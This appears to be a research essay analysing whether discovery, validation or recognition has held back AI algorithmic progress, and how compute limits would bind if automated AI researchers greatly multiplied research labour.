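They also tested the system on 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and their baselines. Other researchers had already implemented these ideas, whether or not they looked promising, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system got 63.6% right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new ideas beat their baselines, because always predicting the more common outcome might have worked well too.

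A later project, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trained models on public leaderboard results and found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at forecasting. It covers only language tasks and hasn't yet measured whether such forecasts help researchers choose better ideas.

When winners are rare, accuracy on pairs can overstate how well a forecaster finds them. Suppose, generously, that a forecaster has a 77% chance of ranking an idea that matters at scale above one that doesn't. If the scores of both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, a cut-off that admits 10% of the other ideas will catch only about 41% of the winners. If 10 of 1,000 ideas are winners, the shortlist will contain about 103 ideas, including four winners. The small test in the earlier example would rank about 96.5% of such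 pairs correctly. Forecasts from written descriptions therefore can't replace a good small experiment, but they take so little compute that a lab could still use them to decide which experiments to run first.

### What peer reviewers can spot

Peer reviewers have more evidence, because they see an idea's results. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, twice measured how often its reviewers agreed by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0%, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement.

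These figures include many papers that both committees rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected about half. Agreement was even lower on which papers deserved talks or other special attention. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers, and only three were on both lists, when chance would have given about one. Inventors weren't much better at judging their own work. In a survey at the same conference, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers got in. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

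Two committees could agree perfectly by counting references, so agreement doesn't show that their judgments are right. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) therefore compared the 2014 review scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between a paper's score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.051, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the rejected papers they could find, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

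That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Cortes and Lawrence could not trace 584 of the 1,264 rejected papers, so their evidence on rejected work also has survivorship bias. Reviewers did slightly better when asked directly about a paper's likely impact (a correlation of 0.16). Their confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers more confident and attract citations.

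None of these studies directly tests whether people can spot a breakthrough from a small experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues asked forecasters to predict winners on published benchmarks, without giving them early results or scaling anything up. The duplicate reviews measured agreement about what to publish, and reviewers care about novelty and clarity as well as performance. Citations measure attention, which may depend on acceptance at a famous conference. An engineer with training curves from several model sizes could well do better than any of these forecasters. But the studies do undermine the idea that experts can reliably recognise the best work by reading about it.

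### When hindsight hides a good idea

Knowing the outcome can also make a good early result look worse than it was. Fischhoff's students were more likely to call an outcome impossible after reading that something else had happened. A researcher who knows an idea was abandoned may likewise dismiss its early results as noise, even if they were as strong as those of an idea that succeeded.

The record of failures is unreliable too, because some of the losers may have been poorly tuned. Melis and colleagues moved the LSTM from last place to first among three designs by tuning all of them properly, so a historian relying on the earlier results would have wrongly recorded the LSTM as a loser. Other ideas may have had benefits that nobody was measuring, as happened with multi-query attention, which speeds up text generation. If many supposed losers are undiscovered winners, small tests predict success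 better than they appear to from the record.

In the thousand-idea example, suppose that 10 of the 99 false alarms were good ideas that engineers tuned badly in the large run. Then 19 of the 108 passing ideas would be good, and the chance that a passing idea is good would rise from 8.3% to 17.6%. It would reach 50% only if 45 of the 99 were good ideas. That seems unlikely if the large tests were at all careful, although nobody can exclude it without repeating them. Poor tuning can also have the opposite effect, since a badly tuned baseline lets useless ideas pass the small test.

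### How to run an unbiased study

A sound study would begin with a dated list of candidates, such as every change to pre-training that researchers propose during one year, including proposals from inside a lab that never become papers. The organisers would close the list before anyone knew the large-scale results and define success in advance, for example as a compute-equivalent gain of at least 1.2 over a tuned baseline at 10²² FLOP.

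They would then test every candidate in small runs, tuning the new and old methods with equal care. Forecasters would record a probability of success for each idea, perhaps alongside one calculated with a fixed rule for extrapolating scaling laws. The engineers tuning the large runs shouldn't see these forecasts, because they might work harder on the favourites.

When winners are rare, a forecaster can get a score that looks excellent without telling good ideas from bad ones. A common measure is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a perfect score is zero. In the thousand-idea example, a forecaster who gives every idea a 1% chance scores 0.0099, while one who makes the best possible use of the small test scores 0.0092. The organisers should therefore compare forecasters with one who always predicts the average success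 rate, and also check how many winners each would have put on a shortlist.

Most importantly, the study has to run the losers at scale too. If it scaled up all 108 passing ideas and found nine winners, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 4% to 15%, which would be narrow enough to refute a claim that most promising small results hold up.

The winners that the small test missed are much harder to count. If the organisers pick 100 of the 892 failing ideas at random and scale them up, they have only an 11% chance of including the one missed winner. If they find none, the result is still compatible with 3% of the failing ideas, or about 26, being winners. The small test might then have caught only about a quarter of all winners, instead of 90%. A better plan is to sample near misses more heavily and weight the results to correct for it. For example, if the study scales up half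 of the near misses, each winner found among them counts as two.

Parts of this design already exist. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on all 25 of their corpora at the full target size, including the ones that had done badly in small runs. However, they compared existing datasets at a billion parameters, not new ideas at the frontier. The 33 unpublished comparisons also included ideas that nobody had selected for success. There is still no set of new training methods that someone has followed from proposal to large run regardless of early results.

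Frontier labs could assemble much of this from dated proposals, experiment logs and records of which ideas they dropped. Such records would be better than the interviews Barnett suggests, because researchers who know the results may misremember what they expected. But the labs can't tell from a log how an abandoned idea would have performed in a large model, so they would still have to train some models with methods they had rejected.

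## Which stage has held progress back?

No one has run a study like that, but the existing record gives some evidence about what delayed good ideas. A stage was *binding* for an idea if giving people more of what they lacked at that stage alone would have led to earlier adoption. They might have lacked chips, engineers, training data or other researchers' attention. If several stages were binding, the most binding was the one where providing more would have saved the most time.

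The stage that uses the most compute may not be the one that delays progress most. Suppose a first trial takes a week and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and validation takes six months and 10²² FLOP. The chips are busy for only one of those six months, and engineers spend the other five writing code. Other developers then ignore the result for four years. In this example, recognition causes the longest delay but uses no compute. Validation uses almost all the compute, yet ten times as many chips would shorten it by less than a month.

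A stage can also hold progress back for reasons other than a lack of compute. Validation, for example, may be slow because nobody has tuned the baseline properly. Showing that compute held progress back therefore takes more evidence than showing that validation did.

### The bill for a thousand ideas

The previous section described a hypothetical screen of 1,000 ideas, in which a small test passed nine of the ten winners and 10% of the rest. The table adds the compute required, assuming 10¹⁸ FLOP for each first test and 10²¹ for each validation. These inputs are illustrative.

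| | 10% of the other ideas pass | 1% of the other ideas pass |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Ideas that go on to validation | 108 | about 19 |
| Validation | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total for each winner found | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |

In the first column, validation takes 99% of the compute. A lab that lets through only 1% of the bad ideas finds the same nine winners with less than a fifth of the total compute, so good judgement helps as much here as a fivefold increase in compute.

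A lab can also use more compute to judge ideas better. The better filter saves about 9 × 10²² FLOP, or 9 × 10¹⁹ for each of the thousand ideas. The lab could therefore use about ninety times as much compute on every first test without using more overall, provided the extra tuning removed nine tenths of the false positives. This supports Lourie and colleagues' case for searching hundreds of configurations at small sizes. Their smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU.

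Validation in practice can take much more than 10²¹ FLOP. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares model architectures, training one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s and costs roughly $100,000. That run uses about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP by the usual approximation. Because of the cost, the team tried several learning rates for each model instead of repeating runs with new seeds.

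Testing 108 candidates with four such runs each would cost about $43 million, and testing 19 would cost under $8 million. Either would be too expensive for a university group but affordable for a frontier company, though not at ten or a hundred times the scale. If each validation took 10²⁴ FLOP, testing 108 ideas once would take almost three times as much compute as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Whether validation compute limits progress therefore depends on who is validating and the size of the model.

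### How much compute was to spare?

*Slack* is the compute available to researchers divided by the compute a given stage used. The table shows the compute of a very large training run divided by Barnett's published total for each innovation, for the year of the innovation and for five years earlier.

| Innovation | Published FLOP | Slack that year | Slack five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3,800 | 0.01 |
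| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 4,100 | 240 |
| New load-balancing method for mixture-of-experts (2024) | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 14,000 | 54 |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 320 | 1.3 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 99 | 0.4 |

The run for 2012 is AlexNet. The run for 2017 is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, which also stands in for 2019. OpenAI's survey found that AlphaGo Zero used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. PaLM (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation) represents 2022, and Llama 3 (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) represents 2024. Some companies may have done larger runs in these years, which would make the true slack greater.

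All five innovations had a lot of slack when they appeared, and the slack for a typical innovation has probably grown since. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year, faster than Barnett's figure of 2.53 times a year for the compute behind an innovation. This is good evidence that a shortage of compute for any single discovery run didn't delay these ideas in the last year or two before they appeared.

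The last column gives more reason to think compute mattered. The transformer's published experiments used about 80 times as much compute as AlexNet, so they would have been an extraordinary project in 2012. That comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because AlexNet trained on two gaming cards and many organisations could have bought more. If we assume growth of 4.1 times a year instead of the leap from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the transformer's slack five years earlier would have been about 3.

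The LessWrong commenter guesses that a first try at a transformer would have needed only 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Two gaming cards running at AlexNet's training speed would have taken between one day and about three weeks. The machine that the transformer's inventors used in 2017 would have taken one to twenty hours at a third of its full speed. So someone could have tried a transformer in 2012, but each failed variant would have taken about 27 times as long as on the 2017 machine, and nobody knew which variant to try.

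That is the main weakness of slack as a measure. Cheaper hardware lets researchers make more attempts, so compute can limit a search even when each attempt uses very little. In the thousand-idea screen, researchers try 111 ideas for each winner. If every attempt used as much compute as the published transformer experiments, a slack of 3,800 would cover about 34 such searches, and a slack of 99 wouldn't cover one. Multi-token prediction passes only because nobody would test every rejected idea so thoroughly.

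Spare compute is also not available to every researcher. A university group with one machine could not use DeepMind's chips, and even inside a large company, a researcher with an unproven idea gets a small allocation.

### Where the laboratories' compute goes

Companies' accounts give a rough idea of how much compute goes into research as a whole. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion.

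Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs, the ones that directly produced released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest item, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. All the final runs came to roughly $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether other companies were similar. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts before listing their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's research spending with the models it released about three months later.

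| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain. About 40% of its final-run spending went on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the research spending still includes video. Z.ai's figure leaves out research run on computers the company owned or leased.

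These are shares of spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle between experiments and while engineers fix bugs, so a dollar of research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final training, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 17.5% of its operations instead of 9.6%, still a minority.

The figures don't separate discovery from validation. Denain and Wu's remainder includes experiments at every scale, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. We also can't safely treat OpenAI's "research" as discovery and its "training" outside the final runs as validation, because Epoch AI notes that nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI divides research from training. In another article, Epoch AI attributes the large share for experiments to the need to test whether algorithms scale, which would make most of it validation.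 That is plausible, and the thousand-idea estimate supports it, but the figures don't confirm it.

Even a perfect breakdown would show only which stage costs most. How companies spend additional money is better evidence of what holds progress back. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and it puts Anthropic's 2025 figure at $4.1 billion. Companies that already have plenty of chips for first tries of new ideas are evidently willing to pay for many more. They must expect additional experiments, synthetic data or larger runs to be worth the price, so R&D compute was scarce in the ordinary economic sense. It could still be less scarce than good researchers, whom the same companies pay heavily to recruit.

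Some of this spending may make up for poor methods. Lourie and colleagues argue that researchers distrusted small experiments because they tuned them too little, and so moved to larger ones. If so, better-tuned small runs could have replaced part of the large-scale validation. Lourie and colleagues tested this only on models of up to 268 million parameters, so it is unclear how much a frontier company could have saved.

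### What researchers say

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked what would happen if a company suddenly had vastly more research labour. Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that compute was already the bottleneck, because a backlog of experiments was waiting to run.

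But the interviewees also said that coding time, rather than compute, usually limits small experiments. That fits the slack estimates and suggests that coding mostly held up first tries, while a lack of chips held up larger tests. One interviewee similarly said that fine-tuning, in which researchers adapt a finished model to a narrower purpose, is limited more by talent than by compute.

The interviewees disagreed about how much compute better judgement could save. One thought that people were already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limited any improvement. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case a lab that picked them more often could learn much more from the same compute. The thousand-idea estimate shows how large the saving could be, since a very good filter cut the compute needed to a fifth of what an ordinary one required.

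*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. They considered hypotheses and planning vital but quick, whereas writing and debugging code took up much of their time, even in senior roles. This doesn't show that good ideas were plentiful, since a researcher may need only an afternoon to have an idea but have a good one only every few years. One participant described frontier work as finding training methods that had never worked on small models, which experiments using little compute would miss.

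Both sets of interviews are small and date from 2024. AI tools now write far more of the code, so coding time probably limits small experiments less than it did then. Forethought's interviewers found their five participants through personal contacts and think the group best represents researchers who expect fast progress.

A much larger survey gives a different impression. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022. For their most significant project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first.

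Gelles and colleagues also asked why researchers had changed their plans over the previous two years. Researchers rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, presumably often by using a smaller model or running fewer comparisons. If so, a lack of compute limited how well researchers tested ideas more than which ideas they tried.

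The survey is weak evidence about frontier language models. About two thirds of those who finished it worked at universities, and many studied robotics or computer vision. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough. People also tend to choose projects that fit the compute they have, so someone who never considered an idea that needed more wouldn't report having rejected it.

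People at the largest companies may feel the shortage of compute most. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed in an interview that ten times as much compute would make the company's work on its Gemini models perhaps five times faster. This suggests that compute was the main limit but not the only one, since work limited only by compute would go ten times faster. However, he was speaking off the cuff about one programme.

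The same disagreement appears in forum debates about whether stopping the largest training runs would stop algorithmic progress. One side points out that people who design more efficient transformers mostly run small experiments and extrapolate, so they have a good idea of how a large run will turn out before it starts. The other side replies that the small runs together use a lot of compute, and that researchers had versions of some famous ideas decades before they had enough compute to show which ones were good. Both can be right, because the first argument is about the size of each run and the second is about the total compute used.

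### Chips, ideas or attention?

Three explanations for slow progress fit parts of this evidence, and each predicts a different outcome had researchers received more compute.

On the first view, researchers had enough promising ideas but too little compute to test them, so more chips would have led to earlier testing and adoption. The backlog, the spending figures and the failures that appeared only in larger models support this view, but it explains less about the companies that innovated with fewer chips. Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek: multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values that a model stores while generating text, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Epoch AI suggests that scarcity can even help, because a company with smaller training runs loses less if a risky idea fails.

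On the second view, good ideas were the scarce input. More chips would have let researchers reject bad ideas faster without giving them many more good ones. The large slack supports this view, as do the many modifications that brought no benefit in fair tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how the two explanations might combine. If researchers find the easy ideas first, each later idea takes more experiments to find, so running short of ideas also makes them run short of compute.

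A shortage of good ideas is hard to distinguish from a shortage of compute for checking them. A lab might have a thousand plausible ideas, ten of them good, and enough compute to validate twenty. More chips would solve its problem, but so would researchers who were better at telling which ideas are good. A queue of experiments therefore shows that validation is delaying the lab, but not whether more chips or better judgement would cost less.

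On the third view, the field already had the evidence and ignored it. Extra compute would have helped only if somebody used it for a demonstration others couldn't overlook. Convolutional networks between 2011 and 2012 fit this view best. Multi-query attention fits it partly, since few developers yet needed the saving it offered. But recognition is a much smaller obstacle inside a company that has run the tests itself. As more of the field's research moved into such companies, slow recognition by outsiders had less effect on what the best models used.

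Lourie and colleagues note that the field took years to settle where to put a transformer's normalization layers. Researchers had plenty of compute for small models, but they mainly lacked a thorough comparison of the two designs. Thousands of tuning runs on small models would have used little compute compared with training the large models that companies were already working on. The delay was in validation, and more chips alone might not have shortened it.

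### If most of the progress came from data

All three explanations rest mainly on the histories of architectures and optimizers. They could be wrong for the field as a whole if most of the recent gains came from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes that claim in its title, and Epoch AI also thinks better data might account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

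In September 2026, researchers published a direct test of the claim. They trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Measured separately, switching from the oldest data to the newest gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest gave a gain of 3.7.

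These two gains multiply to about 44, but making both changes together gave a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Whichever change is counted second therefore adds less than it would alone. The new recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 when counted after the new data, while the new data still adds a factor of about 4 when counted after the new recipe. The new data contributes more in either order, but how much more depends on the order.

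There are three reasons not to apply this result directly to frontier models. First, the runs used about a quarter of the compute in the transformer paper, so they would show little of any gain that grows with scale. Second, the scoring favoured text that resembles the benchmarks. A 2020 collection that added scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code did worse than the older web text it was meant to improve on. Third, some architectural work makes large runs possible without making small ones more efficient. For example, methods that keep a trillion-parameter model stable have little value for a model with a hundred million parameters.

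The result also doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who gave most of the credit to the transformer and a better rule for choosing model size. Their account starts with the LSTM, so it includes the switch to the transformer, which was already standard by 2019, when the data test starts. They also left gains from data out of their total because they considered the published estimates (up to threefold) too uncertain.

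Improvements to training data probably go through the three stages differently. An engineer changes a filter, trains small models on the old and new text, and keeps the better version. The same runs can serve for discovery and much of the validation. Magnusson and colleagues found that they could use such runs to identify the better text collection about 80% of the time. There is often no recognition stage, because a company can use its new data without telling anyone. The engineers' time or the supply of good text is more likely to limit this work than the compute for a large confirming run.

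Large-scale validation therefore looks less important once we account for data. It still matters, because the best data for a small model can be wrong for a large one. Strict filtering helps a small model, which has limited capacity, but may leave too little text for a large one. Wang and Kanamori also found that the best number of times to repeat the data changes with model size.

The balance may also be changing again. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data, and lists new architectures, the Muon optimizer and reinforcement learning as more recent contributors. Even reinforcement learning depended partly on data, because it needed models that already succeeded some of the time.

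### A verdict by period

**Before 2012,** validation was probably the stage that held neural networks back, mainly for lack of adequate hardware (about 75% confidence). Researchers had the central ideas by the end of the 1980s but not the chips to show how well they worked. Faster chips would almost certainly have led to earlier adoption. The main doubt is about data, because large collections of labelled photographs also arrived late, and faster chips alone might have produced impressive results only on small problems. In the final year or two, when suitable graphics cards were already on sale, recognition was the more likely obstacle.

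**From 2012 to 2019,** discovery probably held progress back the most, because good ideas were scarcer than compute. The transformer used a tiny fraction of the compute available in 2017, its advantage showed in small runs, and other researchers adopted it quickly. A researcher who had thought of it two or three years earlier could have tested it. Confidence in this answer is only about 60%, because faster hardware also let researchers try many more variants, so some of what looks like inspiration was probably the result of a larger search. Mixture-of-experts is a clear exception, because the idea already existed but developers spent years making it practical. Weak baselines also slowed the field by making it hard to tell which ideas were improvements.

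Since 2020, validation has probably been the bottleneck for changes to frontier pre-training (about 70% confidence). Companies have had ample compute for first tries, and they have adopted outside ideas within months when they needed them. But they have lacked a way to know, before a very expensive run, which of many promising changes will still help at full size. The chance that chips were the main shortage within that stage is close to 50%, because better tuning and judgement would have prevented so many failed validations. The conclusion that validation was the bottleneck is less certain for data, where engineering time may have mattered more, and least certain for reinforcement learning, where there is no catalogue of innovations and companies publish few of their failed experiments.

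## Which stage would bind if research labour grew and compute did not?

Frontier laboratories have added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two was limiting validation. In a *software intelligence explosion*, a laboratory's research labour would grow vastly while its number of chips stayed the same. AI systems would take over the work of improving AI software, and each improvement would help them find the next one sooner, so progress would keep accelerating on existing hardware.

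Automated researchers would also need some of the chips used for experiments, because running a finished model takes *inference compute*. A chip running an automated researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

### The three stages with an enormous staff

Discovery would change the most. The employees interviewed in 2024 said that coding time usually limited small experiments, and automated researchers could propose ideas and write the code for first trials around the clock. Each trial needs little compute. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could run more than eight million trials of 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day, but only eight validations of 10²⁴ FLOP.

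Better screening would raise the share of those validations spent on ideas that work. In the thousand-idea example, where a first test took 10¹⁸ FLOP and a validation 10²¹, the lab used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to find nine winners. If automated researchers cut the share of bad ideas that pass the first test from 10% to 1%, the same compute would find about 49 winners. If they let no bad ideas through, it would find about 98, and nine tenths of the compute would go on validating ideas that work. A lab that fully trusted its screening could skip validation, but it would first need a long record of validated ideas to justify that trust.

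Beyond that point, the lab has to use less compute for each validation. Abundant labour could also help with this by tuning baselines properly, stopping hopeless runs early and extrapolating from smaller models. But someone still has to train a model large enough to reveal a problem like Muon's runaway attention scores. Automated researchers can also make small experiments less reliable, as happened with the agent that carried old settings over to a new task.

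Recognition would matter much less inside a single lab, because the lab can adopt an idea without persuading anyone else, though somebody still has to approve the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process limit the overall speed when one part gets faster. Review takes almost no compute, so a lab could remove this delay by trusting AI reviewers, at the risk of letting more mistakes into its largest runs.

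Validation is therefore the stage most likely to bind in pre-training (about 75% confidence), if the automated researchers can keep producing worthwhile ideas. How tightly it would bind depends on how well labour can replace compute.

### What a square root implies

A reply in the LessWrong discussion of Josephson's post estimates how much a loss of compute would slow algorithmic progress. It assumes that, for small enough changes:

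pace of progress ∝ (speed of researchers)^0.5 × (compute for experiments)^0.5

With human researchers, cutting compute to a fifth slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. A survey for the *AI 2027* forecast implied an exponent of 0.43, which gives a factor of 2.0. The reply's final estimate is about 2.

If AI systems do all the research, the same fivefold cut in compute also reduces how many of them the lab can run. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so the reply gives their number an exponent of 0.5 within the labour term, or 0.25 overall. Progress then slows by a factor of 5^(0.25 + 0.5), or about 3.3. The reply rounds this up to 3.5 because experiments would probably matter even more once labour was plentiful.

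If labour grows and compute doesn't, the same exponents imply that researchers who think 100 times faster make progress 10 times faster, while 100 times as many researchers make progress only 3.2 times faster. They also imply that a lab with a fixed stock of chips should use one third to run AI researchers and two thirds for experiments. But the exponents are informed guesses about changes near today's conditions, and an intelligence explosion would go far beyond those.

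### Is there a ceiling?

Under the square-root formula, enough labour can make progress as fast as you like. Economists often use a more general formula that allows for a limit:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is labour, all relative to today, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is 0 and α is one half, the equation becomes the square-root formula. When ρ is below 0 and compute is fixed, the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ) times today's, however much labour the lab adds. The table shows the pace with compute fixed and α at one half.

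| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and one estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even unlimited superhuman labour would make research less than six times faster.

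Tom Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that AI research is different, with ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. Davidson also expects a lab with plentiful labour to reorganise its research around it, choosing the route to better AI that needs the fewest large experiments.

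His most direct argument is that a maximum below 10 is implausible, because an unlimited staff could do so much to design better experiments and optimise every part of the system. But the maximum also depends heavily on α, which he treats as less important than ρ. With ρ at −0.2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the maximum from 32 to 6, and lowering α to 0.3 raises the maximum to about 400. Nobody has measured α well, so we can't infer much about ρ from intuitions about the maximum pace.

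Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines one as effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He expects compute shortages to matter mainly in the later stages. The table only partly supports this, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0.

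### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution between labour and compute from the choices companies had made. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses about σ% more compute per employee. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit.

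When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. When they counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because the price per FLOP fell while frontier models grew. If the price per FLOP halves and a frontier run becomes four times as large, a frontier-sized experiment costs twice as much. Companies bought far more compute per employee as it got cheaper, which looks like substitution of compute for labour. But they also spent a growing share on near-frontier experiments, even though the price of those experiments was rising faster than wages, as if labour could not replace them.

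Raw compute is a reasonable unit for discovery, because a first trial of a given size gets cheaper as chips improve. Near-frontier experiments are a better unit for validation if engineers insist on larger tests as models grow. Each estimate could therefore be roughly right for a different stage, though the data are too weak to establish either.

The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. It also puts the same estimate of training compute on both sides of their equation, so the frontier version's close fit is expected. The raw-compute result is fragile too. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ fell to 0.89, low enough for a ceiling to exist, though with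 α at one half that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

Davidson rejects the idea that near-frontier experiments are essential to algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago, yet he sees no slowdown in progress. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but it is weaker than it looks because much of the measured progress may have come from old ideas whose gains grew with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Progress from new ideas could have slowed even if total progress did not.

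Their disagreement is largely about extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu define the number of useful experiments as

x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. They treat x as constant. If automated researchers could raise it from 1,000 to 10,000, a lab could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, and labour would be replacing compute at exactly the stage where compute seemed indispensable. If small models simply don't show the problem or the skill in question, no amount of labour can raise x.

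### What a cap on compute would leave

Barnett asked which past innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. For each possible cap, he counted the innovations in his catalogue whose published experiments fell below it. About half would have been possible with no more total operations than were used to train GPT-2, and about half with hardware limited to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it in rival countries.

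The two caps would block different innovations. ZeRO needed many chips but few operations, so only the hardware cap would block it. A government that imposed both caps would therefore block more than half the catalogue.

Barnett's estimate is probably too pessimistic about discovery. Researchers could have used smaller experiments or run their chips for longer, and the first promising result usually takes much less compute than the published total. He also expects researchers who are short of compute to shift toward ideas that need less of it.

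The estimate is much too optimistic for validation, because the catalogue mostly leaves out later tests at larger scale. Tian and colleagues confirmed their sevenfold gain with a pair of models that took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s at full speed would need two months for that, almost six months for DeepSeekMoE's published experiments, and twelve years for Kimi K2, the run that made Muon famous. A limit on hardware therefore delays moderate-scale validation and in practice rules out flagship runs, while a strict limit on total operations rules out both.

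Producing half of the innovations also doesn't mean making half of the progress. The transformer's published experiments would fit easily under the eight-chip limit, but nobody under that limit could have trained the large models that made it so valuable.

Barnett kept human labour at its historical level, so his analysis can't show what a much larger staff would achieve under the same caps. The caps also become more restrictive if the compute used for innovations keeps growing. He thinks even a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might slow progress in 2028 if his projection for that year holds.

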